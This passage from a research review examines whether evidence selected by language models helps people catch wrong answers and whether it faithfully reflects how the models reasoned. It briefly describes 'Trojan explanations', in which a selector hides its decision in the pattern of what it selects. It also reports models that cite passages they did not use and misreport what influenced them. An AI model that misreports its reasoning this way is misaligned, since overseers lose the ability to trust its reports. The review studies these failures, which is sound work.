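People were about twice as likely to use a right verdict as a wrong one, and the differences between the explanation groups were not significant. Irons and colleagues' participants received the explanation in place of the article, whereas Warren and colleagues' participants could compare the explanation with the documents, and some reported finding errors that way. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Explanations may do less harm when people can easily check them.

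The experiment can't show how much the evidence reduced overreliance, because everyone had access to it. Its 35.7 percent is also not directly comparable with the other studies' figures, because the alternative to using a verdict was to "do more research". That is a sensible choice for anyone who is unsure, so people who chose it had not necessarily found an error. They also chose it for 27 percent of the right verdicts.

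Warren and colleagues adopted this choice after early trials in which they asked people whether each claim was true. People often read the evidence and ignored the system. They paid more attention to the system with the new question and a limit of five minutes per claim. People can therefore treat the same documents quite differently depending on the task, so results from an evidence-only test may not apply to people who are deciding whether to use a system's answer.

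People who trusted the system more reported using the evidence less often, although the correlation was modest (−0.29). If a system is usually right, users may stop reading its evidence, and then the evidence can't help them catch wrong answers.

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints Warren and colleagues' study as a chapter, so the two publications count as one experiment. Sun distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, from its utility, or whether it helps them achieve their goals. An explanation can be plausible and still leave people worse at catching errors.

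### Spoken and written evidence

González and colleagues showed most clearly that selected evidence can help people detect errors. They hired 75 Mechanical Turk workers for each of seven conditions. Each worker accepted or rejected a system's answers to 40 questions that people had typed into Google, and the system was right on half of them. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for rejecting one.

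With only a spoken answer, people made the correct decision 57.2 percent of the time. This rose to 68.1 percent when the system also stated its confidence. Adding the sentence that contained the answer raised it to 75.6 percent and reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 40 to 34 percent. People also accepted more of the right answers, so the evidence did more than make them more willing to accept any answer.

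The benefit depended on whether people read or heard the evidence. With a whole passage of about 100 words, people made the correct decision 77.6 percent of the time when they read it on a screen, but only 70.4 percent when a computer voice read it aloud, which took 30 to 40 seconds. Listeners can't easily go back to a detail or skip what they don't need. On a screen, the passage did slightly better than the single sentence (74.7 percent), though that difference may be due to chance. An evidence-only test on a screen could therefore favour a selection that works poorly in a voice assistant.

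People's impressions did not reflect these differences well. At least 80 percent found each kind of support helpful, whether it was the system's confidence alone or some form of evidence. Half of those who saw only the answer also called the response helpful.

The choice of questions probably made the evidence look somewhat more useful than it is. González and colleagues reasonably wanted clear cases, so they removed questions where the system was right but its evidence didn't support the answer. In real use, some right answers come with poor evidence, and people will either reject those answers or learn to accept answers that the evidence doesn't support.

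González and colleagues examined the questions that misled people most and found that 60 to 65 percent of the errors involved evidence that sounded relevant but didn't answer the question. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents, but the evidence described him as a Portuguese Catholic priest and friar and didn't mention adoption. People shown only the evidence might also write "Saint Anthony", since he is the only saint in the sentence, but they could easily feel unsure, whereas people given the answer don't need to ask where it came from.

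Another 30 to 35 percent of the errors involved evidence that shared words with the question, as in the baseball example. These errors more directly challenge the idea that if people can answer a question from the evidence, it will also help them check an answer. The baseball sentence has enough information to reject "30", but the reader has to notice that the number covers both leagues.

### Supported answers that are false

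When Menick and colleagues trained and tested GopherCite in 2022, they asked raters to judge separately whether an answer was "plausible" and whether it was "supported". An answer was plausible if it would be a reasonable reply to the question in a conversation. It was supported if the quotation was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". Sun uses plausibility differently, to describe the explanation rather than the answer.

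| Question | GopherCite's answer | Content of the quotation | Plausible | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the ancestors of the domestic goat originate? | Western Asia | Wild goats in western Asia were the source of domestic goats | Yes | Yes |
| When did the pubs run dry in the poem *9-3*? | 17 March 1977 | Lines from the poem, with no date | Yes | No |
| Why do strawberries have their seeds on the outside? | They are the only fruit that does | The same statement | No | Yes |
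| What does drinking Red Bull give you? | Wings | The company's slogan | Yes | Yes |

A quotation supports the strawberry answer, but the answer explains nothing. The date for the poem sounds like a proper answer, but the quotation gives no reason to believe it. Confidence ratings alone would not distinguish these two failures.

The ratings vary with the quality of the evidence. Menick and colleagues paired correct answers to 115 questions with different texts. Raters called 83.5 percent of these answers both plausible and supported when human annotators had chosen the text, 51.3 percent when a word-matching program had picked a sentence, and 3.5 percent when the sentence was random. They also called 80 percent of GopherCite's own answers to these questions plausible and supported. The 2019 confidence test did not include this kind of comparison between texts.

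Raters judged the answer that Red Bull gives you wings to be both plausible and supported, although it is false. Menick and colleagues found many such cases with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to attract false answers. Raters judged 59.3 percent of GopherCite's answers to be plausible and supported. When they saw lists of correct and incorrect answers instead of the quotations, they judged only 22.2 percent to be both true and informative.

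Many of these questions invite a joke, a myth or a line from fiction, so the gap would be smaller for ordinary questions. The raters also seem to have known that some of the answers weren't literally true. But the format itself favours such answers, because there may be nothing to quote in support of a true one. A page with Red Bull's slogan is easy to find, whereas few pages state that the drink does not make people grow wings.

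GopherCite's training adds to the problem. GopherCite learned to score well with a separate model that predicted which answers raters would prefer. Neither the raters nor that model received the full document, so they could not penalise a quotation whose missing context would change its meaning. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that such a system can cherry-pick, for example by quoting one study when several others failed to replicate it. An evidence-only test also leaves out the missing context, so people who saw only the Red Bull slogan would probably answer "wings" with high confidence.

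### Measuring errors, time and confidence together

Irons and colleagues' results show what error rates and time add to confidence. Converted to 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong, they come to roughly this:

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Checking time, in minutes | 76 | 55 | 42 |
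| Average confidence (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The times are approximate because Irons and colleagues timed only correct judgements. Someone compiling data for a medical review would probably prefer the passages, since a wrong entry could do more harm than rechecking a correct one, while someone who wants quick answers about a hobby might choose the explanations. Average confidence doesn't help either of them choose.

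Studies should report how often people accept wrong answers separately from how often they reject correct ones. A test that counts only accepted wrong answers would favour evidence so poor that people reject everything. Overall accuracy alone would depend heavily on how often the system happened to be right.

The time people take is hard to interpret without error rates, because they may be faster when the evidence is clear or when they have stopped checking. Measuring time separately for right and wrong answers helps. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources raised the average time from 1.05 to 1.24 minutes when Theta was right, and from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes when it was wrong. The larger increase for wrong answers may mean that people noticed a conflict and tried to resolve it.

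Confidence remains useful if researchers report it for each kind of decision. A person who accepts a wrong answer is probably more likely to check it later if their confidence is low. In a small preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions. They accepted its wrong first answer in 9 of 13 cases, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7. When they accepted a right answer, their average confidence was 5.97. The samples are too small for a precise comparison, but people did not appear less confident when the answer was wrong.

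None of these studies had one group answer questions from the selected evidence and another group use the same evidence to check a proposed answer. That would be the most direct test of whether evidence that helps people answer correctly also helps them catch wrong answers. For each question, the checking group would see either a right answer or a tempting wrong one, with the evidence the system selects for that answer. If the checkers catch more errors on questions that the other group could answer correctly from the same sentences, the evidence-only test is a reasonable substitute for a checking test.

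A third group could write their own answer from the evidence before the system's answer appears. Warren and colleagues describe this approach, known as cognitive forcing, as a way to make people think before they accept advice. People would probably have caught the mistake about the National League this way, though each question would have taken some extra time. The approach would not have helped with the Red Bull question, because people's own answer from the evidence would match the system's.

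## Whether the evidence shows how the model reasoned

The evidence a model selects can help people answer a question and catch the model's mistakes, even if the model did not use it to reach its answer. People who read the three sentences about Shirley Temple will be equally confident whether the model answered from memory or worked through the sentences one by one.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

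Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Sun also treats faithfulness as a separate requirement, because a readable and persuasive explanation may still misrepresent the model.

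Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness. Anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Evidence that people marked in advance can't serve as the standard either, because it reflects how people think a model should answer. Agreement with HotpotQA's supporting facts, like human judgement, therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

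Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

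This argument rules out people's opinions as the standard, but people can still take part in a test. In forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg also discuss, people see the input and the explanation and predict the model's output. Researchers then check these predictions against the model's actual output. For example, they could ask people whether a system would still answer "Chief of Protocol" if the sentence about the film named a different actress, and then run the system on the changed text.

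### Keeping the evidence and removing it

The usual tests of faithfulness change the model's input and leave people out. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, propose two measures. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to its own answer when it reads the full text $x$. Let $r$ be the selected evidence and $x \setminus r$ the text without it. Then

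$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r).$$

Sufficiency here means sufficiency for the model. A low value is good because the model loses little when it reads only the evidence. A high comprehensiveness value means that the model loses a lot when the evidence is missing. Neither measure depends on whether the answer is right.

Suppose a model gives "Chief of Protocol" a probability of 0.90 with all ten paragraphs, 0.85 with only the three selected sentences, and 0.80 with everything except those sentences. Sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.10. The three sentences are nearly enough to produce the original probability, but removing them lowers it only slightly. The model may be using support elsewhere in the paragraphs, the wording of the question, or an answer memorized in training.

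A fourth measurement, with the question alone, would narrow this down. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.30 without any text, then the selected sentences and the remaining text each raise it a great deal, even without the other. When given both, the model may use either or both. If the probability without any text is already 0.78, the model could mostly answer from the question alone, and none of the text had much effect. Neither result would show whether the model connected the film to Temple and Temple to her post, since a single phrase in the third sentence might produce the same 0.85.

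Results on the two measures also need to be compared with those for random selections. DeYoung and colleagues scored the words of each text with three methods. Attention uses weights that the model computes for each word. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's vector. LIME repeatedly alters the input and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. The table gives results for MultiRC, averaged over selections of different lengths. Agreement with human-marked evidence is measured by the area under a precision-recall curve, where higher is better.

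| How the words were chosen | Agreement with people | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.036 |
| Gradients | 0.224 | 0.064 | 0.077 |
| LIME | 0.208 | −0.079 | 0.213 |
| Random | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.029 |

The words that agreed best with people's choices mattered little more to the model than random words did. LIME's words agreed less well with people, but removing them had by far the largest effect on the model (the highest comprehensiveness). Their negative sufficiency means that the model became surer when it saw only those words. LIME has an advantage on such measures because it finds its words by altering the input. Still, attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets but never had the highest comprehensiveness.

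All of these numbers are harder to interpret because a model trained on complete paragraphs may lose confidence when the remaining text is odd, even if it didn't need the missing words. For example, removing the sentence that introduces Shirley Temple leaves a later "she" with nobody to refer to. Researchers can retrain the model on shortened texts, but then they are testing a different model. DeYoung and colleagues reuse the original one. Deleting random text of the same length gives some idea of how much the damage itself contributes, and removing whole sentences probably does less damage than removing scattered words.

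### Faithful by construction

Some systems don't need such tests, which is the best reply to these doubts. If a reader model receives only the selected evidence, nothing else in the text can have influenced it directly. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) built a system called FRESH on this principle in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. A first model learns the task from full texts, and its attention or gradients determine which words to extract. A separate model then learns to answer from the extracts alone. With 20 to 30 percent of the text, the second model scored almost as well as one that read everything, with an F1 of 0.94 against 0.95 on film reviews and 0.67 against 0.68 on MultiRC.

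DeYoung and colleagues accept the argument. They call such systems "inherently faithful" and report no removal measures for them. Jacovi and Goldberg are more sceptical of the general idea and want researchers to test any method claimed to be interpretable by design.

The guarantee would also hold for a selector that picked sentences at random, because the reader would still receive nothing else, so those sentences would be a faithful account of its input. Faithfulness by construction therefore doesn't make the evidence good, and people's confidence may not differ between good evidence and random sentences. Jain and colleagues in effect ran an evidence-only test with a random condition. For each of 100 texts per dataset, three crowdworkers judged from an extract whether a film review was positive, or whether a proposed answer to a MultiRC question was true, and rated their confidence from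 1 to 4. Accuracy is calculated from the majority judgment of the three.

| Continuous extract chosen by | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: confidence | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 3.44 | 87% | 3.50 |
| FRESH | 92% | 3.31 | 69% | 2.78 |
| An earlier selector-reader system | 88% | 3.39 | 57% | 2.90 |
| Chance | 84% | 3.18 | 65% | 2.85 |

On MultiRC, people were about as confident with a random extract as with one chosen by either system, and about as accurate as with one chosen by FRESH. The 2019 test didn't include this comparison. Confidence was still of some use as a measure, because it rose clearly with human-selected evidence, but it didn't distinguish either system's selections from random ones. The film review results are less informative here, because almost any long extract from a review reveals the writer's opinion.

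### A selector that has already decided

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't explain why the selector chose this text or how the reader used it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show how serious the first omission can be with an imagined review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative. But it has also learned to choose words that people would choose, so it passes only "disappointed" to the reader, which answers "negative".

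The explanation is faithful to the reader, which received only the word "disappointed", but not to the system, whose answer would change if the film were about Hawaii. A person who saw only that word would also answer "negative", probably with high confidence, and could not notice the prejudice.

A selector can also pass on its decision through the pattern of what it selects, for instance by marking words near the start of a text for one answer and near the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To see whether this might happen, they trained a separate model to predict a system's decisions from the positions of the selected words alone. On film reviews from IMDB, it predicted correctly 69.1 percent of the time for an older selector-reader system and 54.2 percent for FRESH, where guessing would give 50. As they point out, this doesn't prove that the reader used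 the pattern. The pattern may have another cause, such as reviewers placing praise and criticism in different parts of a review.

Selecting whole sentences leaves less room for such codes, but a question-answering selector hardly needs one. If it picks the answer "Chief of Protocol" and then shows the reader a sentence that mentions no other government post, the reader can only choose that answer.

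Some researchers deliberately make the selector predict the answer before choosing evidence. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes selection as a cooperative game in which nothing controls what information stays outside the selected text. It proposes a selector that uses its own predicted answer to choose the evidence, while an opposing model checks that the unselected text contains nothing useful. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly propose that a system answer from the full text first, then select evidence for that answer and verify it. Users of such a system would at least know that they were reading a justification and not the material the answer came from.

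To test a selector-reader system as a whole, researchers need to change the text outside the selection. If replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the full review changes the answer, the displayed evidence is missing something that affected the answer. To examine the second gap, researchers need to change the text inside the selection. Deleting the film sentence from the three Temple sentences and running the reader again would show whether its answer depended on that link or only on finding a government post.

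### What the 2019 reader received

The reader in Chen and colleagues' system has the same limited guarantee, but in the best version its sentences came from five merged chains. It is unclear whether the workers in the human test saw this merged text. If they saw only the top chain, they judged different evidence from what the best reader used, and if they saw the merged text, their confidence wasn't about a single reasoning chain.

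Merging also makes it harder to tell how the reader reached its answer. In the South Korean example, a merged selection could contain both the word match that the selector ranked first and the correct chain that it ranked fifth. The reader could use either to answer correctly. Chen and colleagues could have checked which it used by removing the linking sentences and leaving the one with the answer.

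Their results give some indirect evidence that linking sentences made little difference to the reader's answers. A selector trained on shortest-path chains picked 1.5 sentences on average, and one trained on chains that overlap with the question picked 2.0. The longer selections matched the supporting facts much better (64.5 against 56.8), but the reader's answer F1 was only half a point higher (66.0 against 65.5). The longer selections also contained the answer slightly more often, which may explain even that gain.

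*Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?* tested this more directly with whole HotpotQA paragraphs, leaving out comparison questions. One condition gave the model only the paragraph with the answer. Another added the paragraph that leads to it and placed that one first, so the model had the full chain in order. The researchers trained a separate model for each condition, which avoids the problem of unnatural inputs.

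| Reader model | Answer paragraph only (F1) | Both, in order (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.86 | 79.15 |
| BERT with a step that matches the answer paragraph against the question and the first paragraph | not reported | 80.77 |
| The original HotpotQA model | 70.00 | 70.75 |
| The same model with the matching step | 70.23 | 74.26 |

Adding the first paragraph of the chain raised BERT's score by only 1.3 points. When the two paragraphs came in random order, its score fell to 75.27, lower than with the answer paragraph alone. The matching step raised both models' scores, so the first paragraph contained useful information that they had mostly failed to use.

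We can't infer from a score of 79 with a full chain that a model followed the chain, because it would score nearly as well with half of it. But the small gain from the full chain doesn't prove that BERT ignored the first paragraph when it had both. A model may use a sentence it doesn't need, as Gemma apparently did in Meng and colleagues' experiment.

### Citations that move with a few words

Many current systems write an answer and cite passages for it in the same response. The model can see the other passages too, so the system's design doesn't guarantee that the answer came from the cited ones. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also helped cause the model to make it. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany can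 answer from memory and then look for a passage that agrees. The resulting citation is correct but not faithful, and a reader can't tell this from the response.

To detect such citations, Wallat and colleagues took a short phrase from an answer by Command R+, a Cohere model designed to answer with citations. They added the phrase to a different document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when the document was random, and in 57 percent when it was relevant to the question but had not been cited before.

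Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and with a control in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still there.

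This happened with 9 to 15 percent of the cited statements on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and with 3 percent on a set that used other web pages. The control doesn't explain why these rates are so far below 57 percent. When researchers only add words to an uncited passage, taking them away restores the original text and citation, so the control rate is practically zero. The model, prompt, choice of phrase and scoring all differed between the two studies, and any of these could explain the gap.

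Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading. The altered passage does contain the planted words, and the model was told to answer from the passages, so citing that passage arguably follows the instructions. The answer may still have come from the article about Ledger. The test shows only that the citation can change while the answer stays the same, but that is enough to make citations an unreliable record of where an answer came from. A person who saw only the altered plot summary would probably answer "Heath Ledger" too.

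Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, all trained from the same Qwen model with rewards based mainly on correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully, and one was slightly worse on the web questions. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement remains possible. All the models received fixed passages, though the agents would normally search for their own.

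### Whether the answer changes

Other tests check the answer instead of the citation. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked seven open models to decide legal questions and name the authority behind each decision. The models named the right authority in 67 to 100 percent of their responses. In one task, the models chose which of five statements a cited case supports. Replacing the case's name with "Doe v. Roe" changed their choice at most 22 percent of the time.

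That low figure is weaker evidence of poor reasoning than it appears, because the surrounding text remained and a careful lawyer might have chosen the same statement. A fairer test kept the facts of a human rights case the same but asked about a different article of the European Convention. With one pair of articles, six of the models changed their verdict in 31 to 59 percent of cases. But the same facts can show a violation of both articles or neither, so an unchanged verdict isn't always a failure. The test also used only thirty cases per model, and just rewording the question changed 14 to 23 percent of verdicts in the five models tested that way.

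In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) apply the removal test to individual answers. They give a model information that points to a certain answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage, then remove it and sample four new answers. If the model gave that answer with the information, they count the information as influential when the answer appears at most once in the new samples, and as not influential when it appears three or four times.

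The evidence in the earlier example would usually not count as influential under this rule. If a model still answers "Chief of Protocol" with probability 0.80 after the removal, the chance that it gives this answer in at least three of four attempts is $0.8^4 + 4 \times 0.8^3 \times 0.2 = 0.82$. Yet the model may well have used the evidence before it was removed. Zhou and colleagues say that they measure whether the answer depends on the information, not what happens inside the model.

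They also asked models to end each answer by naming what it had relied on. Eleven leading models were poor at reporting whether a user's suggestion had influenced their answer. GPT-5.5 named the suggestion in 55 percent of the cases where it was influential and in 23 percent of those where it wasn't. Nine others named influential suggestions in at most 31 percent of cases. When accuracy was averaged across the two kinds of case, the models scored between 50 and 66 percent, where guessing gives 50.

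Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on the results of their own removal tests, which raised this accuracy to between 85 and 90 percent. Training only on users' suggestions made the models worse at reporting other kinds of information, so the researchers had to include retrieved passages, tool outputs and other models' answers. After this broader training, Qwen3-8B still gave a wrong report in about one response in six, mostly by crediting information that agreed with an answer it would have given anyway.

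## Whether people and models need the same intermediate text

Chen and colleagues took people's confident answers as a sign that their chains were a strong intermediate abstraction. This assumes that if a text is enough for people to answer a question, it is also enough for a model. Experiments suggest that this is roughly true of quoted passages, but it is much less certain for the reasoning that language models now write before they answer.

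### Four requirements

An intermediate abstraction has to keep what is needed to answer the question, which could mean several things. The text might have to be short, contain enough information for the reader model, and contain enough for other readers, including people. It might also have to affect the answer, so that a relevant edit to the text changes the answer.

| Requirement | How to check it | The 2019 chains |
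|---|---|---|
| Short | Count the sentences | Two or three on average |
| Enough for the reader model | Score the model's answers from the text alone | F1 of 70.3, against 75.4 with the supporting facts |
| Enough for other readers | Have people or other models answer from it | F1 of 75.0 for people, keeping the best of three answers |
| Affects the answer | Edit the text and run the reader model again | Not tested |

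The evidence-only test covers only the third requirement, and only for people. Asking for their confidence also measures how sure they feel, but not whether the reader model can use the sentences or would answer differently without them.

A text can also meet all four requirements without explaining anything. If the intermediate text for the Corliss Archer question is just "Chief of Protocol", it is short, any reader can answer from it, and changing it to "Chief of Staff" changes the answer. Some experiments on generated reasoning therefore remove any stated answer first. That is hard to do with selected evidence, which usually has to contain the answer.

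### How short an extract can be

Many systems explain their output by looking for the shortest extract of the text that still leads the model to the same output. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, tested whether such extracts also work for people. They built LimitedInk, which extracts a set share of a text, and used it to produce extracts of five lengths, from 10 to 50 percent of the words, from each of 100 film reviews. As a control, they took random extracts of the same lengths from the same reviews.

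Workers on Mechanical Turk saw an extract from a review with the rest of the text replaced by dots, guessed whether the review was positive or negative, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. None of the 110 workers saw the same review twice, and each extract received about six answers.

When the extracts contained 10 percent of the text, people were right 61 percent of the time with the system's extracts and 63 percent with random ones, and they were no more confident with the system's. People did better with the system's longer extracts than with random text. The table gives people's F1, which combines precision and recall in choosing the label, for each kind of review.

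| Share of the text | System, negative reviews | System, positive reviews | Random, negative reviews | Random, positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The gains levelled off when the extracts reached about 40 percent of the review, whereas most earlier systems extracted 10 to 30 percent. Selectors rewarded for brevity may therefore extract too little text for people.

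The result at 10 percent may have arisen because workers could also report that an extract was empty. Shen and colleagues coded positive answers as 1 and negative ones as 2, but the standard deviations they report are too large for only two options. They fit if "empty" counted as 0 and workers chose it for about 16 percent of the system's extracts and 4 percent of the random ones. If those answers counted as wrong, workers who did choose a sentiment were right about 73 percent of the time with the system's extracts and 65 percent with random ones. Even so, the system's extracts would be poor explanations, since workers would have marked about one in six as empty.

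A model can also produce the right output from words that would misinform a person. In one example, the extract includes "life-affirming" but leaves out the "not" before it. The model correctly classified the review as positive, and a person who saw the extract would probably agree, but both judgments would rest on a misreading of what the reviewer wrote.

The 40 percent figure does not apply to question answering, because opinions are spread throughout a review, while the answer to a factual question may be in one sentence. The three Temple sentences are enough, though they are far less than 40 percent of ten paragraphs. The model had also classified all 100 reviews correctly, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to an extract that supports a wrong output. The highest confidence level meant that the extract showed a clear attitude and reflected the full review. This is partly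 a judgement of whether the evidence is sufficient, so the ratings are not directly comparable with those in the 2019 test.

### Passages that help some models more than others

Models also differ from each other in what they need. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) counted a passage as useful to a model if the model answered a question wrongly without it and correctly with it. They found such passages for four open models and compared them with passages human annotators had chosen. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

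| Model | No passages | Passages chosen by people | Passages useful to this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 36.2 | 70.5 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.7 | 67.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.4 | 71.6 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.5 | 73.6 | 82.2 |

Zhang and colleagues selected the passages in the last column by checking which ones led the model to a correct answer, so part of that column's lead comes from the selection method.

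Models did worst with passages that were useful to a different model. This may also be partly an effect of how usefulness is defined. If the first model already knows the answer, no passage can count as useful to it, so the second model may get no passage for that question.

Passages that people chose (middle column) nearly tripled Qwen3-8B's accuracy and roughly doubled that of every other model. So for questions that one passage can answer, evidence that people consider good is also good for these models, although not the best possible. On two of the datasets, only about half of the human-chosen passages counted as useful to a given model, partly because the models could already answer some questions without them. The useful passages also tended to have wording that was more predictable to the model, so a passage that is clear to people can still be hard for a model.

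None of this shows whether people and models depend on the same sentences within a multi-hop selection. Researchers could test this by removing the same linking sentences from the text given to both. If deleting the film sentence made people unsure who played Corliss Archer but left the reader model's answer unchanged, people would need a sentence that the model does not.

### Reasoning that trains models well but reads badly

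Many language models now write a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Developers usually train models to write traces that lead to correct answers rather than traces that are easy to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared how such traces affect models' performance with how people rate them.

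They used questions about events that overlap in time, each with a set of facts that contains the answer. For these questions they prepared four kinds of trace:

- the original reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China
- a summary of that reasoning by GPT-4o-mini
- an explanation that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards
- a short correct derivation, which a program assembled from the relevant facts

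They then trained four small Llama and Qwen models on each kind. Training on R1's original reasoning gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B. For all four, training on the correct derivations gave lower accuracy than training on the summaries or the explanations.

People's ratings showed the opposite pattern. A separate group of 25 people rated each kind of trace, and they saw five questions, each with its answer and trace. All scales run from 1 to 5.

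| Trace | "I could follow each step" | Consistent with the facts | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's reasoning | 3.46 | 3.34 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 4.24 | 2.87 |
| Later explanation | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Correct derivation | 4.84 | 4.84 | 2.31 |

So for most models, the most helpful traces were also the hardest for people to follow. But the models used these traces as training examples, not as evidence for the question at hand. A long trace may teach a model to work through more steps, which would help it on new questions even if a short derivation is the better basis for answering the original one. Raters also saw the answer, so the experiment measures how readable the traces seemed, not whether people could use them to find it.

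Reasoning does not have to be hard to read, either. *R2IF* (2026) trained a small Llama model by rewarding reasoning that fit its decisions when calling software functions. A small group of eight people rated its reasoning at about 4.8 out of 5 on similar scales, much higher than the 2.3 to 3.3 for three other versions of the model.

### What people can do with generated reasoning

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, ran something close to an evidence-only test on generated text. People answered a question, read a model's reasoning, and answered again. The reasoning came from GPT-3 and two versions of T5, all now very old models. Reading it changed the majority answer from wrong to right for 18 percent of the questions in one dataset and 15 percent in another. Whether the model answered correctly was almost unrelated to whether its reasoning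 helped people.

Asking people a question before and after they read the model's reasoning is a good way to separate what they knew from what they learned, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The model's reasoning dated the start of the movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early. Joshi and colleagues counted this reasoning as useful because it led people to the right answer, "yes".

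People's preferences are not a reliable guide either. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with HotpotQA questions among the tasks. People preferred formats that begin with a plan or split the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at finding planted errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the preferred formats, they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often, and some reported high trust but little willingness to check. The HotpotQA results alone can't show this difference, because only two of the six formats had planted errors in that task.

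### Which steps depend on which

The links in a chain of quoted sentences, such as the three about Temple, are fairly easy to see. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can find such links in generated reasoning.

Levy and colleagues used reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 primary-school maths problems. For each of 50 questions, 80 people with university degrees saw the reasoning up to a target sentence, then picked which of four earlier sentences would change what the model wrote at that point if it were deleted. The researchers had determined the right choice by making each deletion and having the model write the next sentence again.

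People chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed, the majority answer was right only 40 percent of the time. They did better on R1's reasoning (37.8 percent) than on Qwen3's (20.9 percent). Their expected scores had no clear relation to their actual scores, though everyone scored so low that a relation would have been hard to detect.

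One example shows why the task is so difficult. A man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model starts its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". The earlier sentence that repeats the numbers from the problem is a natural choice, but the model could do without it because the problem already gave the distance. The test measures what makes the model write a particular sentence next, which can differ from what it needs to solve the problem. People may misjudge what makes the model write a sentence and still be able to check whether the solution is correct.

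Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step affected the final answer. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, continue its solutions to maths problems 50 times from every step, and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. Only about 2 percent of steps clearly changed that rate by more than 10 percentage points.

These steps are hard to recognise. In one solution, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and the chance of reaching its final answer does not change. Later it writes that the coordinates of point A may be wrong, and that chance rises from 52 to 94 percent. Du and colleagues trained other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. These models reached about half of the best score that the noisy measurements allowed on wrong solutions, but only 10 to 20 percent of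 it on correct ones. Although the judges were models, they had training for the task that an ordinary reader lacks.

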